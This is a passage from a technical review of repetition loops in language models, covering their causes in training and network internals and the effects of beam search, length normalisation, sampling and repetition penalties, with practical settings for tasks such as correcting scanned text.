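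Ordinary training may also encourage repetition because of the order in which models learn. In *Mitigating the Learning Bias towards Repetition by Self-Contrastive Training for Open-Ended Generation*, Guan and Huang trained a small GPT-2 from scratch on 1,000 Wikipedia passages and tracked its predictions. Early in training, at about 90% of positions, the model's top choice was a token that had already appeared. It learned to predict repeated tokens faster than new ones, and it learned only gradually when not to repeat. Developers normally stop training when error on unseen text begins to rise, which happened here after 1,500 steps. At that point the model still predicted far more repetition than the real text contained. Further training brought repetition down to about the human level, but by then the model had memorised its training passages and its continuations made little sense.

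Guan and Huang's other experiment tested how looping under the ordinary objective depends on the training data. They trained the same kind of model on three versions of Wikipedia text. The share of greedy outputs that ended in loops was 60.4% with normal articles, 96.0% with randomly mixed sentences, and 1.7% with text where neighbouring sentences shared almost no words. They suspect that the model trained on mixed sentences could learn to avoid repetition only within a sentence and did not learn how one sentence should follow another. They used only a small GPT-2 and caution that much larger models may behave differently.

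### Copying inside the network

A language model contains many attention heads, components that each use earlier tokens in their own way. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) describes a kind called an induction head. When the text contains A followed by B, and A then appears again, an induction head raises the probability of B. After "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", it promotes "sat on the mat". This copying is useful when a prompt gives examples of a task to imitate, but loops also require it. A survey, *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (2026), describes a theory that loops occur when induction heads outweigh all other heads, so that almost all the probability goes to the copied token.

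Hiraoka and Inui (2024), in *Repetition Neurons*, searched for neurons linked to repetition among the hundreds of thousands of intermediate values that a network computes for each token. They collected 1,000 repetitive outputs from each of four models with 1.8 to 3 billion parameters, then compared each neuron's average activity in the 30 tokens before the repetition began with its average in the 30 tokens after. A small number of neurons became much more active, and their activity kept growing as the repetition continued.

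The researchers then set these neurons to zero from the point where new texts began to repeat. The number of repetitive outputs fell by up to 25%, or 35% with the best settings, so they attribute roughly 30% of the problem to these neurons. Forcing the neurons on in texts that hadn't repeated caused some of those texts to loop. Forcing random neurons on also caused many loops, though fewer, which suggests that almost any disturbance to a network can start one.

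When the researchers switched on repetition neurons in a model writing about kitchen sinks, the model finished its sentence and then copied sentences from before the switch. The neurons seem to encourage copying from earlier text, which fits with what induction heads do. The survey describes repetition neurons as often amplifying the signal from induction heads, but Hiraoka and Inui found the two in matching layers in only one of the three models they compared.

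This evidence is more relevant to how loops continue than to how they start, since Hiraoka and Inui selected the neurons because they were active once a second copy had begun. Switching off the copying machinery altogether would also harm a model's ability to learn from examples in its prompt, which relies on the same heads. *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025) studies this trade-off.

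### Editing a single neuron

In *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?*, Lazaridis, Sharma and colleagues (2026) permanently changed a few neurons in four Gemma 4 models that loop on long factual lists, then counted loops in complete outputs. When asked for the 88 constellations, the smallest model got most of the first 47 entries right and then filled entries 48 to 88 with "Volans".

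In that model, reversing the sign of one neuron's contribution removed all 13 loops in the 128 outputs used to choose the edit. On new prompts and new random seeds, it did much less:

| Model and edit | Loops before, of 96 | Loops after, of 96 |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest model (E2B), one neuron | 6 | 4 |
| Smallest model (E2B), two neurons | 6 | 1 |
| E4B, three neurons | 18 | 2 |
| 31B, 1,062 neurons | 13 | 3 |
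| 26B, three groups of neurons | 9 | 6 |

The one-neuron edit fixed five of the six loops but created three new ones. The two-neuron edit worked better, but the lists then covered 69.5% of the correct items instead of 79.5%. On the 26B model, the chosen edit did no better than random edits of the same size. Four of the six new prompts were rewordings of prompts used to choose the edits, and all the loops occurred on those four, so the test gives little evidence about other tasks.

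The method for finding the right neurons was also unstable. When Lazaridis and colleagues repeated the search on six other looping outputs per model, the most important layer never matched the one they had originally picked. This is evidence against a single loop circuit that an engineer could find and remove.

With limits of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens, the two larger models often failed in another way even after the edits. They questioned and restated the same uncertain fact for thousands of tokens, sometimes without repeating a sentence exactly. The researchers call this doom looping and suspect that the models don't know the fact. If so, no edit that suppresses repetition can supply it.

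### Can the data account and the weights account be told apart?

If the data account is right, models trained on the same text should repeat in similar ways. On the weights account, the trained network itself matters, whatever text it learned from. In *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition*, Vera Zúñiga (2026) compared 17 existing models to see whether the evidence could decide between the two accounts.

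The test starts with two random tokens. At each step, the model's most probable next token joins them and the oldest token drops out, so the model always sees just two tokens. Vera Zúñiga ran the test from 96 starting pairs per model and counted how often a run ended with one token repeating forever. He called a model a funnel if at least 30% of the runs ended this way and at least 30% ended at the same token. Eight of the 17 models were funnels.

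Pythia and GPT-Neo models were trained on the same large collection of text, the Pile. In Pythia-160M, 43% of runs ended in a self-repeating token, compared with 5% in GPT-Neo-125M, a model of similar size from the same laboratory. The difference persisted in Pythia models from 70 million to 1 billion parameters and in GPT-Neo models up to 2.7 billion. So training text and model size together don't determine how often a model's runs end this way.

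Runs in both model families tended to reach the newline token. In Pythia, a newline led to another newline, but in GPT-Neo it didn't, although more than half the runs in the two larger models ended up at one. Vera Zúñiga suggests that the training text determines where the runs go and something in the trained network determines whether they stay there.

The census can't show what that something is, because the two families differ in their training schedules, vocabularies and much else, and Pythia was the only funnel family he could test on the Pile. It also can't refute Li and colleagues, who changed the training text and measured the result, whereas he only compared finished models. Pythia was still a funnel when trained on a version of the Pile with duplicates removed, at 43% against 46% with the original Pile. But those models went through much of the text a second time, which reintroduced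 repetition.

The test is also far from ordinary use. When Vera Zúñiga gave models 16 tokens of context instead of two, the self-repeating endings disappeared in four of six models, and a nine-token prompt could change a model's class. A model that scores zero can still loop, because a run can settle into a cycle of several tokens. The census gives reason to doubt that the training text explains everything, but it doesn't predict which model will loop on a scanned page.

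The census supports Li and colleagues on inflow. The final tokens had very high inflow, but so do all common words. The final token had higher inflow than most words of similar frequency in only one of the 13 models where the comparison was possible.

### Why reasoning models brought loops back

Pipis and colleagues attribute the heavy looping of reasoning models to errors in what the models learned. Developers often build small reasoning models by distillation, training a "student" on text written by a stronger "teacher". If a student copied its teacher perfectly, it would loop no more than the teacher. But on the contest problems, a 1.5-billion-parameter student looped in 30% of its greedy answers, compared with 4% for its 32-billion-parameter teacher. The student looped in 51% of its answers to the hardest problems and 13% to the easiest.

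Their explanation is that a hard step competes with an easy one. Suppose the teacher takes the correct next step with probability 0.7 and goes back to restate something with probability 0.3. The student learns to restate easily, but it can't tell the correct step from four others that look equally plausible. Maximum-likelihood training then spreads the 0.7 over all five, giving each 0.14. Restating keeps its 0.3 and becomes the most probable choice. Greedy decoding takes it, arrives at the same decision again, and makes the same choice. In general, if restating has probability $p$ and there are $n$ indistinguishable steps, restating wins whenever

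$$p > \frac{1-p}{n}$$

Pipis and colleagues reproduced this in their graph-walking task, where the small model had to choose between five branches. Greedy decoding reached the goal in 5.5% of runs, worse than the 20% expected from guessing, because the model kept returning to the start.

In a second version of the task, the correct behaviour was to pick a branch at random each time. The trained model came close, giving each branch a probability within about 0.05 of the correct 0.2. But it favoured the same branches at every visit, so greedy decoding revisited one branch about 12 times on average and found the goal in 44% of runs. Every temperature tested above zero raised this to about 99%.

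In the harder task, randomness helped much less. Even when the training data included some exploration of wrong branches, the model at temperature 1 needed 67 steps on average, compared with 25 for a perfect learner. Pipis and colleagues therefore regard temperature as a stopgap, because it gets the model out of the loop but leaves the correct step too improbable. Real reasoning models showed the same pattern. At high temperature, student models rarely looped but wrote much longer answers than their teachers.

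Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Circular Reasoning*, built a set of 700 problems designed to provoke loops, including long division, the Tower of Hanoi puzzle and logical paradoxes. They separated loops of repeated digits from loops of repeated statements. They report no significant link between looping and the size of the model, which seems to contradict Pipis and colleagues. Some of their figures are:

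| Model | Parameters | Statement loops | Digit loops |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 distillation of Qwen | 7B | 44.9% | 17.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 distillation of Qwen | 14B | 37.1% | 19.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 distillation of Qwen | 32B | 36.0% | 14.0% |
| Qwen3, reasoning | 8B | 10.4% | 18.9% |
| Qwen3, reasoning | 14B | 5.4% | 22.0% |
| Qwen3, reasoning | 32B | 4.3% | 26.4% |
| Qwen2.5, instruction-following | 7B | 0.8% | 19.0% |
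| Qwen2.5, instruction-following | 32B | 0.6% | 24.8% |

Within each reasoning family, the larger models had fewer statement loops, as Pipis and colleagues would expect. Digit loops followed no such pattern and were about as common in models that don't reason at length. The looping that came back with reasoning models consists almost entirely of statements, so the two papers disagree less than they appear to. Distillation doesn't always increase looping, since another distilled model with 8 billion parameters looped less than the ordinary Qwen3 of the same size.

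Duan and colleagues also found that just before a statement loop, the model gets stuck and writes more and more sentences that begin with words such as "But" or "Wait". These sentences mean much the same thing in different words, and exact repetition follows later. This sequence is consistent with the competition between hard and easy steps, and it resembles the doom looping in Gemma 4.

### Which accounts fit together

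The data account and the copying-circuit account are compatible, since one concerns what a model learns and the other where the network stores it. Vera Zúñiga connects the two by citing Aoyama and Wilcox (2026), who found that the frequency of repeated word pairs in the training text determines whether induction heads form. Learning errors also fit, because ordinary text teaches a model to copy, and the model then copies wherever it can't predict what should come next.

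Researchers disagree about what matters most. Welleck and colleagues called the likelihood objective a primary factor, Li and colleagues called that explanation superficial, and the census shows that the text doesn't determine the outcome either. The inflow account has the weakest support, because two separate tests found that inflow adds little once researchers control for repetition or word frequency.

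For someone correcting scanned pages, the competition between hard and easy steps is probably the most useful of these ideas. Suppose a smudged word has ten plausible readings that share a probability of 0.8 equally, so each gets 0.08. Greedy decoding will then pick the first word of a line the model has already written if that word has a probability of just 0.09. None of these studies tested this on scanned pages, but it is a good reason to look for loops first on the pages the OCR software read worst.

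## Choosing the beam width

Beam search can avoid some of the loops that occur in greedy decoding, because it keeps several partial outputs and compares them later. It helps most when the input largely determines the output, as in correction or translation, and a width of about 5 gives nearly all of the gain. No width prevents loops in open-ended writing. Very wide beams produce outputs that are too short or even empty.

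### The search, step by step

Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, give a compact version of the procedure. For a beam width of k:

1. Start with one empty output and a score of 0.
2. Extend every unfinished output in the beam by every token in the vocabulary, and add the log-probability of the new token to the score. Carry over finished outputs, which end with the end token, unchanged.
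3. Keep the k outputs with the highest scores and discard the rest.
4. If the best of them is finished, return it. Otherwise, go back to step 2.

With a beam width of 5 and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, step 2 scores up to 250,000 candidates, but the model processes only five partial outputs.

It is safe to stop at step 4 because no log-probability is above zero, which means an unfinished output that scores lower than a finished one cannot catch up.

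Other versions of beam search stop at a different point. Shaham and Levy (2021), in *What Do You Get When You Cross Beam Search with Nucleus Sampling?*, describe one that stops when all k outputs in the beam are finished or the search reaches the length limit. A finished output keeps its place in this beam unless k better ones appear. Kasai, Sakaguchi and colleagues (2024), in *A Call for Clarity in Beam Search*, note that two common libraries, Hugging Face Transformers and fairseq, store finished outputs separately and stop once they have k of them. Kasai and colleagues add a "patience factor" that changes how many finished outputs the search collects. They found large differences in summary quality between versions of beam search, so the same width can give different results in different software.

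Some speech recognition systems stop decoding as soon as the beam contains any finished output, according to *A Generalized Formalism of Auto-Regressive Decoding for Speech Processing* (2026).

### A loop that a beam of two avoids

Suppose a model has just correctly translated "Es zieht" as "There is a draught.", which is five tokens including the full stop. It now gives a probability of 0.4 to the end token and 0.6 to "There", which would start the sentence again. After "There", it gives 0.9 to each of the four tokens that complete the copy.

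Greedy decoding picks "There" because its probability is 0.6, compared with 0.4 for the alternative, and then writes the whole copy. Next, it faces the same choice again, but repetition is now even more likely because each copy raises the probability of the next.

Beam search with a width of 2 keeps both possibilities. They share the first sentence, so the comparison depends only on what follows it:

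| Next token of the copy | Output that has ended | Output that repeats |
|---|---|---|
| There | 0.400 | 0.600 |
| is | 0.400 | 0.540 |
| a | 0.400 | 0.486 |
| draught | 0.400 | 0.437 |
| . | 0.400 | 0.394 |

The finished output keeps its probability of 0.4, while each token of the copy lowers the probability of the repeating output. By the end of the copy, that probability has fallen to 0.6 × 0.9⁴ = 0.394. The finished output now ranks first, so the search stops and returns "There is a draught."

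The example ignores all other partial outputs. In practice, a third candidate such as "There's a draught." could have a higher probability than the finished output at some step. In Shaham and Levy's version, a beam of 2 would then drop the finished output, but a beam of 3 would keep it. This is one reason to use a width slightly above 2.

### Dividing by length can bring the loop back

Length normalisation, the usual correction for the bias towards short outputs, divides the total by the number of tokens $T$, or by $T$ raised to a power $\alpha$ below 1:

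$$\text{score}(y) = \frac{1}{T^{\alpha}} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

This can reverse the ranking in the example. Suppose the five tokens of the first sentence had probabilities of 0.4, 0.9, 0.9, 0.6 and 0.9. The second copy costs what it did before, but from the third copy on, each token of the loop has a probability of 0.99. At the end of the second copy and every later one, the end token has the remaining 0.01. With $\alpha = 1$, the scores of the finished outputs are:

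| Copies of the sentence | Tokens, with the end token | Total log-probability | Total divided by length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (correct) | 6 | −2.66 | −0.44 |
| 2 | 11 | −7.28 | −0.66 |
| 3 | 16 | −7.33 | −0.46 |
| 4 | 21 | −7.38 | −0.35 |
| 10 | 51 | −7.68 | −0.15 |

The correct output ranks first by a wide margin on total log-probability. Dividing by length ranks four copies above one, and ten above four. With $\alpha = 0.6$, the loop ranks above the correct output once it reaches seven copies. The other common correction, a fixed bonus for every token, has the same weakness. Each extra token of the loop lowers the total by only 0.01, so even a bonus of 0.02 per token makes the score rise as the loop gets longer.

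The stopping rule determines how far the search follows a loop. Stahlberg and Byrne's rule, applied to the raw totals, ends the search after the second copy. A rule that stops at k finished outputs usually ends it early too, if some other short output finishes. But a search that continues as long as a better score is possible can follow the loop up to the length limit.

In translation, *Breaking the Beam Search Curse* (2018) found that a better stopping rule alone improved length-normalised search by 0.9 BLEU points. BLEU scores a translation from 0 to 100 by how many words and short phrases it shares with a human one.

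### Why the benefit depends on the task

In the example, the end token had a probability of 0.4 because the model had translated everything in the source. A story has no such point after its second sentence, so the end token has a very low probability there, and the copy competes mainly with new sentences. If a copy has ten tokens with a probability of 0.9 each, the whole copy has a probability of 0.35. A new sentence of the same length would have a probability of only 0.001, even if each of its tokens had a probability of 0.5. The loop is then one of the most probable outputs, so a wider beam still finds it.

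When transcribing a scanned page, a decoder may either continue to the next line or repeat earlier text. If the next line has ten tokens, each with a probability of 0.95, the line has a probability of about 0.60, which is higher than the repeated text's 0.35.

Riley and Chiang (2022) tested this directly in *A Continuum of Generation Tasks for Investigating Length Bias and Degenerate Repetition*. They took German–English and Chinese–English translations of TED talks and cut each source sentence to a percentage of its length, from 0% to 100% in steps of ten, but left the English side whole. They trained separate models on each version, keeping the type of model and the kind of text the same. At 100% the task is ordinary translation, and at 0% the model writes English sentences with no source.

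With the full source, the outputs were about as repetitive as the human translations. Repetition increased steadily as the source got shorter and was obvious when only 10% remained. With 20% of one sentence, a beam of 4 produced a text containing "he's the first person in the world" three times. Wider beams produced less repetition, but Riley and Chiang suspect that this is because their outputs were shorter.

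With little of the source left, greedy decoding also produced output that was far too long, and wide beams produced output that was far too short. Riley and Chiang compare this to the behavior of a model that gives each word a fixed probability regardless of context. In such a model, the most probable output is empty, because every output must contain the end token and each additional word lowers the total probability. But "the" is more probable than the end token at every step, so greedy decoding writes "the" forever.

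They also drew 1,000 random samples for each sentence, which showed no excess repetition and almost no length problem, even for the models with little source text. The faults therefore come from searching for the most probable output, and they affect only a small part of what the model could write. In scan correction, a page with large unreadable areas probably resembles a shortened source, so loops and missing text are both more likely.

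Wiher, Meister and Cotterell (2022), in *On Decoding Strategies for Neural Text Generators*, compared decoding methods on five tasks, using a different model for each kind of task. Some of their results, with the larger of two GPT-2 models for the stories, are:

| Decoding method | Stories that end in a loop | German–English translation (BLEU) | Human rating of summaries (8-point scale) |
|---|---|---|---|
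| Greedy | 98.5% | 40.1 | 3.7 |
| Beam width 5 | 90.7% | 41.0 | 5.2 |
| Beam width 10 | 88.0% | 41.2 | 5.2 |
| Top-p, p = 0.85 | 5.7% | 29.4 | 4.0 |

With the smaller GPT-2 model, greedy decoding and a beam of 10 both looped in 95.7% of stories. On every other task, fewer than 1% of the outputs ended in a loop. Beam search improved summaries much more than translations, and in dialogue, human raters scored it slightly below greedy decoding. Since summaries rarely looped, their improvement must have come mostly from better wording or content.

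Holtzman and colleagues counted the total and distinct three-word sequences that beam search produced at different widths. The average output length fell steadily as the beam widened, but the number of distinct sequences stayed the same, far below the number in human text. At widths of 64 or more, two GPT-2 models stopped generating immediately when given a prompt about unicorns in the Andes.

### When wide beams return nothing

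The translation systems of 2016 to 2021 had the same problem. They were small models trained only to translate, usually one sentence at a time, so the results below may not apply to current language models.

Koehn and Knowles (2017) tested different beam widths on eight language pairs in *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation*. Quality peaked at a width between 4 (Czech to English) and about 30 (English to Romanian), and in almost all cases it fell at larger widths. Dividing scores by output length moved the peak to between 30 and 50 in almost all cases and improved the best result for five pairs, but quality still fell with wider beams. The main cause of the decline was that wider beams produced shorter translations.

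Shaham and Levy's results without division by length show how sudden the drop can be:

| Beam width | English–French (BLEU) | German–English, one letter at a time (BLEU) | Summaries (ROUGE-L) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40.3 | 33.3 | 35.5 |
| 2 | 40.7 | 33.6 | 36.2 |
| 4 | 40.8 | 33.6 | 36.5 |
| 10 | 40.5 | 33.5 | 36.6 |
| 40 | 39.6 | 27.4 | 36.1 |
| 80 | 38.7 | 18.1 | 35.7 |
| 320 | 11.8 | 5.3 | 28.1 |

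ROUGE-L measures overlap with a human-written summary. In all three tasks, widths from 2 to 10 gave nearly the same result, a little better than greedy decoding. The model that wrote one letter at a time got worse at much smaller widths, probably because its outputs had many more tokens, which makes a full translation less probable compared with a very short one.

Stahlberg and Byrne found out what these systems considered the most probable translation. They used an exact search, which is possible because a partial output can be dropped for good once its score falls below that of any finished output. They ran it on 2,169 English sentences to translate into German:

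| Search | BLEU | Output length compared with the human translation | Sentences where the search missed the most probable output | Empty outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 29.3 | 1.02 | 73.6% | 0% |
| Beam width 10 | 30.3 | 1.00 | 57.7% | 0% |
| Exact | 2.1 | 0.06 | 0% | 51.8% |

For more than half of the sentences, the most probable translation was empty, and this was true of almost all source sentences longer than 40 tokens. A 40-token translation whose tokens each have a probability of 0.8 has a total probability of 0.00013, so an empty output is more probable even if the end token has a probability of just 0.001 at the first step. Greedy decoding and narrow beams discard the end token at that step because many other tokens are more probable. A beam of several hundred can keep it, and every other translation then becomes less probable than the empty one as it gets longer.

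A larger model preferred the empty output for only 25.8% of the sentences, so better models may have less of this problem.

Murray and Chiang (2018), in *Correcting Length Bias in Neural Machine Translation*, saw the same failure in ordinary beam search with a width of 1,000. On Russian to English, 37.3% of the outputs were empty, and BLEU was more than 20 points lower than with a width of 10. Adding a bonus for each word, tuned for the width of 1,000, recovered 22 points. Dividing scores by length worked less well for Stahlberg and Byrne. On the shorter sentences where they could run the comparison, it raised exact search from 27.2 to 36.4 BLEU, but beam search with a width of 10 reached 37.0 without it.

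*Empirical Analysis of Beam Search Performance Degradation in Neural Sequence Models* (Cohen and Beck, 2019) gives a more general explanation. Across three tasks, wide beams tended to return outputs that began with a very improbable token and continued with tokens that were very probable given that start. These outputs were usually worse than less probable ones without this pattern. An empty output is an extreme case, since the improbable token is the end token and nothing follows it. When Cohen and Beck barred the search from taking very improbable tokens, quality no longer declined at large widths.

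Meister, Vieira and Cotterell (2020), in *If Beam Search is the Answer, What was the Question?*, asked why narrow beams work at all if they so often miss the most probable output. They proved that beam search solves a different problem exactly. For greedy decoding, this problem is to maximise

$$\log P(y \mid x) - \lambda \sum_{t} \bigl(u_t(y_t) - \min_{v} u_t(v)\bigr)^2$$

as $\lambda$ becomes very large. Here $u_t$ is the surprisal of a token, the negative logarithm of its probability, and the minimum is the surprisal of the most probable token at that step. The second term penalises any step that picks something much less probable than the best choice. A narrow beam enforces a similar penalty on its k outputs together.

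Meister and colleagues connect this to a theory in psychology that speakers prefer to spread information evenly over a sentence. In their English–French translation tests, plain beam search scored 36.4 BLEU at a width of 5 and 14.7 at a width of 500. With penalties for uneven surprisal, it still scored about 36 at that width.

Evenness can't explain good text in general, though, because looping text is also very even, with every token highly probable. The theory applies to comparisons between sentences with the same meaning, so it fits translation, where the source determines the content, much better than it fits stories.

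### What studies of current models find

Recent papers still recommend narrow beams when the input determines most of the output. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* says widths of 2 to 5 are usually sufficient and notes that sampling is now more common for open-ended text. *Beyond Tokens* (2026), a survey of decoding methods, recommends beam search when output length is fairly predictable, but warns that beam search tends to produce repetitive text. *Assessing the Impact of Typological Features on Multilingual Machine Translation* (2026) also favours widths of 3 to 5 over greedy decoding, but bases this on studies from 2016 to 2020. The evidence on very wide beams for current models is therefore limited.

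*Beyond Decoder-only* (2025) compared a beam of 5 with sampling at temperature 0.7 for translation with language models, including a 7-billion-parameter translation model and an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. Beam search gave consistently better translations but took significantly longer. Because the comparison was with sampling, it doesn't show how much of the gain greedy decoding would have achieved.

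In speech recognition, a larger model can be a better use of computing power than a wider beam. *OWLS* (2025) compared models of different sizes with roughly equal amounts of computation:

| Model size (parameters) | Beam width | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 billion | 10 | 8.33% |
| 2 billion | 4 | 4.69% |
| 4 billion | 2 | 4.52% |
| 9 billion | 1 | 4.52% |

The word error rate is the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words in the correct transcript. The smallest model made almost twice as many errors as the largest, even with a beam of 10.

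Wang, Zou and Min (2025) report the most detailed recent test of beam search as a remedy for loops in *Solving LLM Repetition Problem in Production*. Their company used a language model to describe the code of banking software as lists of business rules, lists of function calls, and diagrams. Under greedy decoding, the model often repeated text, such as a function name or the closing word "endif", until it reached the length limit. When Chen and Wang asked three more models for structured output, 1% to 34% of the outputs looped.

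A normal run took about 28 minutes. Wang and colleagues varied the beam width and a setting called early stopping, which ends the search as soon as it has k finished outputs:

| Beam width | Loops without early stopping | Average minutes | Loops with early stopping | Average minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (greedy) | 77.3% | 91.9 | – | – |
| 3 | 45% | 65.2 | 5% | 29.5 |
| 5 | 60% | 73.5 | 0% | 27.8 |
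| 10 | 55% | 78.3 | 0% | 30.1 |

Early stopping mattered much more than beam width. Wang and colleagues explain that a search that runs too long can return to a repetitive output. Division by length might be the reason, as in the example with four copies of "There is a draught.", but this is a guess because they don't list a length correction among their settings.

The test was small, with 22 greedy runs, 10 runs with a beam width of 5 and no early stopping, and 20 runs with a beam width of 5 and early stopping, all from one company's application. If the true rate of loops were 14%, 20 runs would still contain no loops about 5% of the time. The result is good evidence that early stopping helps, but it doesn't show that a beam width of 5 eliminates loops.

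### Which width to try, and what it costs

These starting points are for models that someone runs on their own machines, where the software offers beam search:

| Task | First width to try | What to watch for |
|---|---|---|
| Correction of scanned text | 1, then 3 to 5 if pages loop | loops on badly damaged pages |
| Translation | 4 or 5 | missing sentences |
| Speech transcription | 1 with a large model, up to 5 with a small one | loops, missing speech |
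| Summaries | 5 | summaries that are too short |
| Stories and other open-ended text | none; use sampling | loops at any width |

The advice on scanned text is the least certain, because none of these studies varied the beam width on that task. The closest evidence is about correcting grammar. Riley and Chiang report a 2022 finding by other researchers that a grammar correction model concentrates its probability on a few outputs and that, unlike in translation, the most probable output is not degenerate. A wide beam should therefore neither help nor harm a correction model much. For speech, OpenAI's widely used recogniser Whisper uses five beams by default.

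At any beam width, it makes sense to turn on early stopping and set the length limit slightly above the input length. If the software divides scores by length, a tight limit also allows fewer repetitions, so a looping output is less likely to outscore the correct one.

Beam search increases memory use more than running time. A model stores intermediate results for all the text so far, and beam search needs a separate set for every partial output. Wang and colleagues measured 62.5 gigabytes for a width of 5, compared with 12.5 for greedy decoding. The time rose by only 18.6%, from 28.0 to 33.2 minutes, because the hardware processes the five outputs in parallel. This doesn't match the 27.8 minutes in their comparison of widths, so the extra time is uncertain. If greedy decoding already fills the machine's memory, a width of 5 leaves room for only about a fifth as many pages at once, and the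 whole job could take much more than 18.6% longer.

Loops also slow decoding. If a normal page needs 300 tokens and a looping page runs to a limit of 3,000, loops on 2% of the pages add 18% to the total, about as much as the wider beam did in that measurement. For a large collection where loops are rare, the fastest plan is to run greedy decoding on everything and rerun only the pages that hit the limit with a beam of 5.

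## Sampling and repetition penalties, and what they cost

Sampling lets the decoder pick less probable tokens, and repetition penalties lower the scores of tokens that would repeat earlier text. Both reduce loops in open-ended writing. In a task such as post-OCR correction, where the right output is mostly a copy of the input, sampling adds errors, and some penalties can stop the model from copying at all.

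### Temperature and top-p

If $z_v$ is the logit of token $v$, $T$ the temperature and $V_p$ the set of tokens that top-p keeps, the two settings together give each token the probability

$$P'(v) = \frac{e^{z_v/T}}{\sum_{u \in V_p} e^{z_u/T}} \text{ for } v \text{ in } V_p, \text{ and } 0 \text{ otherwise}$$

In Holtzman and colleagues' experiment with GPT-2 Large, nearly three quarters of the greedy passages were repetitive. Top-p sampling with p = 0.95 cut the share to 0.36%, about the level of human text. The benefit depends on leaving enough randomness in the sampling. Repetition rose steeply at temperatures below 0.9, and sampling from the 40 most probable tokens at a temperature of 0.7 left 8.86% of passages repetitive.

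*Typhoon OCR 2* (2026) has figures for a copying task. Its developers had a 2-billion-parameter model read page images, with four outputs for each of 160 prompts, and counted how many ran to the limit of 6,144 tokens:

| Decoding | All outputs | Page layout as JSON | Page text as Markdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 13.1% | 15.6% | 18.8% |
| Temperature 0.6 | 7.5% | 12.2% | 0.8% |
| Temperature 0.8 | 5.3% | 8.9% | 0% |
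| Temperature 1.0 | 1.4% | 2.3% | 0% |

A little randomness was enough for running text, but JSON, a format of nested labels and values, needed much more.

These counts don't measure how randomness affects the words. Suppose a page has ten smudged words, and for each the model gives 0.7 to one reading and 0.3 to another, and these probabilities are accurate. Greedy decoding gets seven right on average. Sampling at temperature 1 gets 5.8 right on average, because it picks the correct reading with probability 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58 each time. Staruch and Graliński (2026), in *Precision–Recall Trade-off on the Inference Level for LLMs in Grammatical Error Correction*, rejected sampling for much the same reason, arguing that there is no justification for picking a less probable correction without further information.

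### Penalties on single tokens

The presence penalty $\beta$ and the frequency penalty $\alpha$ subtract from the logit of any token that has already appeared. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* combines them in one formula:

$$z'_v = z_v - \alpha \cdot \text{count}(v) - \beta \cdot [v \text{ has appeared}]$$

The bracket is 1 if the token has appeared and 0 if not. If a page has already used "the" twenty times, a frequency penalty of 0.5 subtracts 10 from its logit, which divides its odds by about 22,000. The model then produces a twenty-first "the" only if the word had an extremely high probability before the penalty.

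The multiplicative penalty $\theta$, which most software simply calls the repetition penalty, works differently:

$$z'_v = \begin{cases} z_v/\theta & \text{if } z_v \ge 0 \\ z_v \cdot \theta & \text{if } z_v < 0 \end{cases}$$

The effect of this formula depends on the arbitrary zero point of a model's logits, a flaw that Hollows (2026) worked out in detail in *Gauge dependence and structured-output corruption in sign-branched repetition penalties*. Adding the same number to every logit changes no probability, but it does change the effect of the penalty. For example, a penalty of 1.3 lowers a logit of 20 to 15.4, which makes the token less probable than any unpenalised token that was up to 100 times less probable before. If 10 is first added to every logit, the same penalty lowers that token from 30 to 23.1, and the factor rises to 1,000. The same setting therefore has a different strength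 on every model.

Hollows decoded five models greedily with a repetition penalty of 1.3, once with all logits shifted up by 5 and once with them shifted down by 5. Between 58% and 96% of the tokens differed between the two runs, mostly because one early difference, typically within the first ten tokens, changed the text that followed. Without a penalty, the two runs were identical. The presence penalty avoids this problem because it subtracts a constant, which has the same effect however the logits are shifted.

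The damage is easiest to see where the format requires repetition. A 7-billion-parameter code model, asked for JSON that followed 200 real-world schemas, produced valid output 97% of the time without a penalty, 95.5% with a penalty of 1.1 and 23% with a penalty of 1.3. The penalty applies to every closing bracket and quotation mark because each has appeared before. Lazaridis and colleagues found a similar effect in program code. At 1.30, the small Gemma 4 E4B model began to invent commands to replace ones it had already used, and 8 of 30 long programs passed, compared with 30 of 30 at 1.15. The 31-billion-parameter model passed all 30 at every setting.

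The penalty also depends on the software. Ollama, a popular program for running models locally, applies a penalty of 1.1 by default. The Transformers library applies the penalty to raw logits in greedy decoding but to log-probabilities in beam search, where a penalty of 1.3 left the JSON intact but suppressed less repetition. Switching from greedy decoding to a beam of 5 with the same penalty therefore also changes how the penalty is applied.

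Penalties on single tokens also work only with a large vocabulary. *One Byte, One Token* (2026) describes a model that generates text one byte at a time, from a vocabulary of 256. Presence and frequency penalties had no effect on its loops, because within a few steps nearly every common byte had appeared and the penalties lowered all their scores together.

### Why a bounded penalty can leave a loop locked

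Chen and Wang explain why some penalties fail however long the loop runs. Let $q$ be the continuation probability and $d$ the penalty on the token that continues the loop. If no other token carries a penalty, the log-odds of continuing become

$$\ln\frac{q'}{1-q'} = \ln\frac{q}{1-q} - d$$

Top-p sampling with p = 0.9 always picks the repeated token if its log-odds, after any penalty, are at least ln(0.9/0.1) = 2.2. Penalizing competing tokens only makes the repetition harder to break.

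Suppose $q$ is 0.999, which gives log-odds of 6.9. A presence penalty of 1 lowers them to 5.9, and the position stays locked even after a hundred copies, because the penalty does not grow with repetition. A frequency penalty of 0.5 over the whole text grows with each copy. After ten copies it reaches 5, which lowers the log-odds to 1.9, and the loop can end. Under greedy decoding, the loop ends only when the loop token scores below a rival. If the remaining 0.001 belongs to a single unused token, that happens after fourteen copies.

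The model's preference for the loop also grows, but it levels off or rises only slowly, so a penalty that keeps growing overtakes it. The guarantee holds only if the model gives some probability to tokens the text hasn't used yet, because only those are sure to carry no penalty. The penalty also stops growing if the software counts only a limited number of recent tokens. With llama.cpp's default 64-token window, a token that appears once in a 20-token loop is counted at most four times, so a frequency penalty of 0.5 stops at 2.

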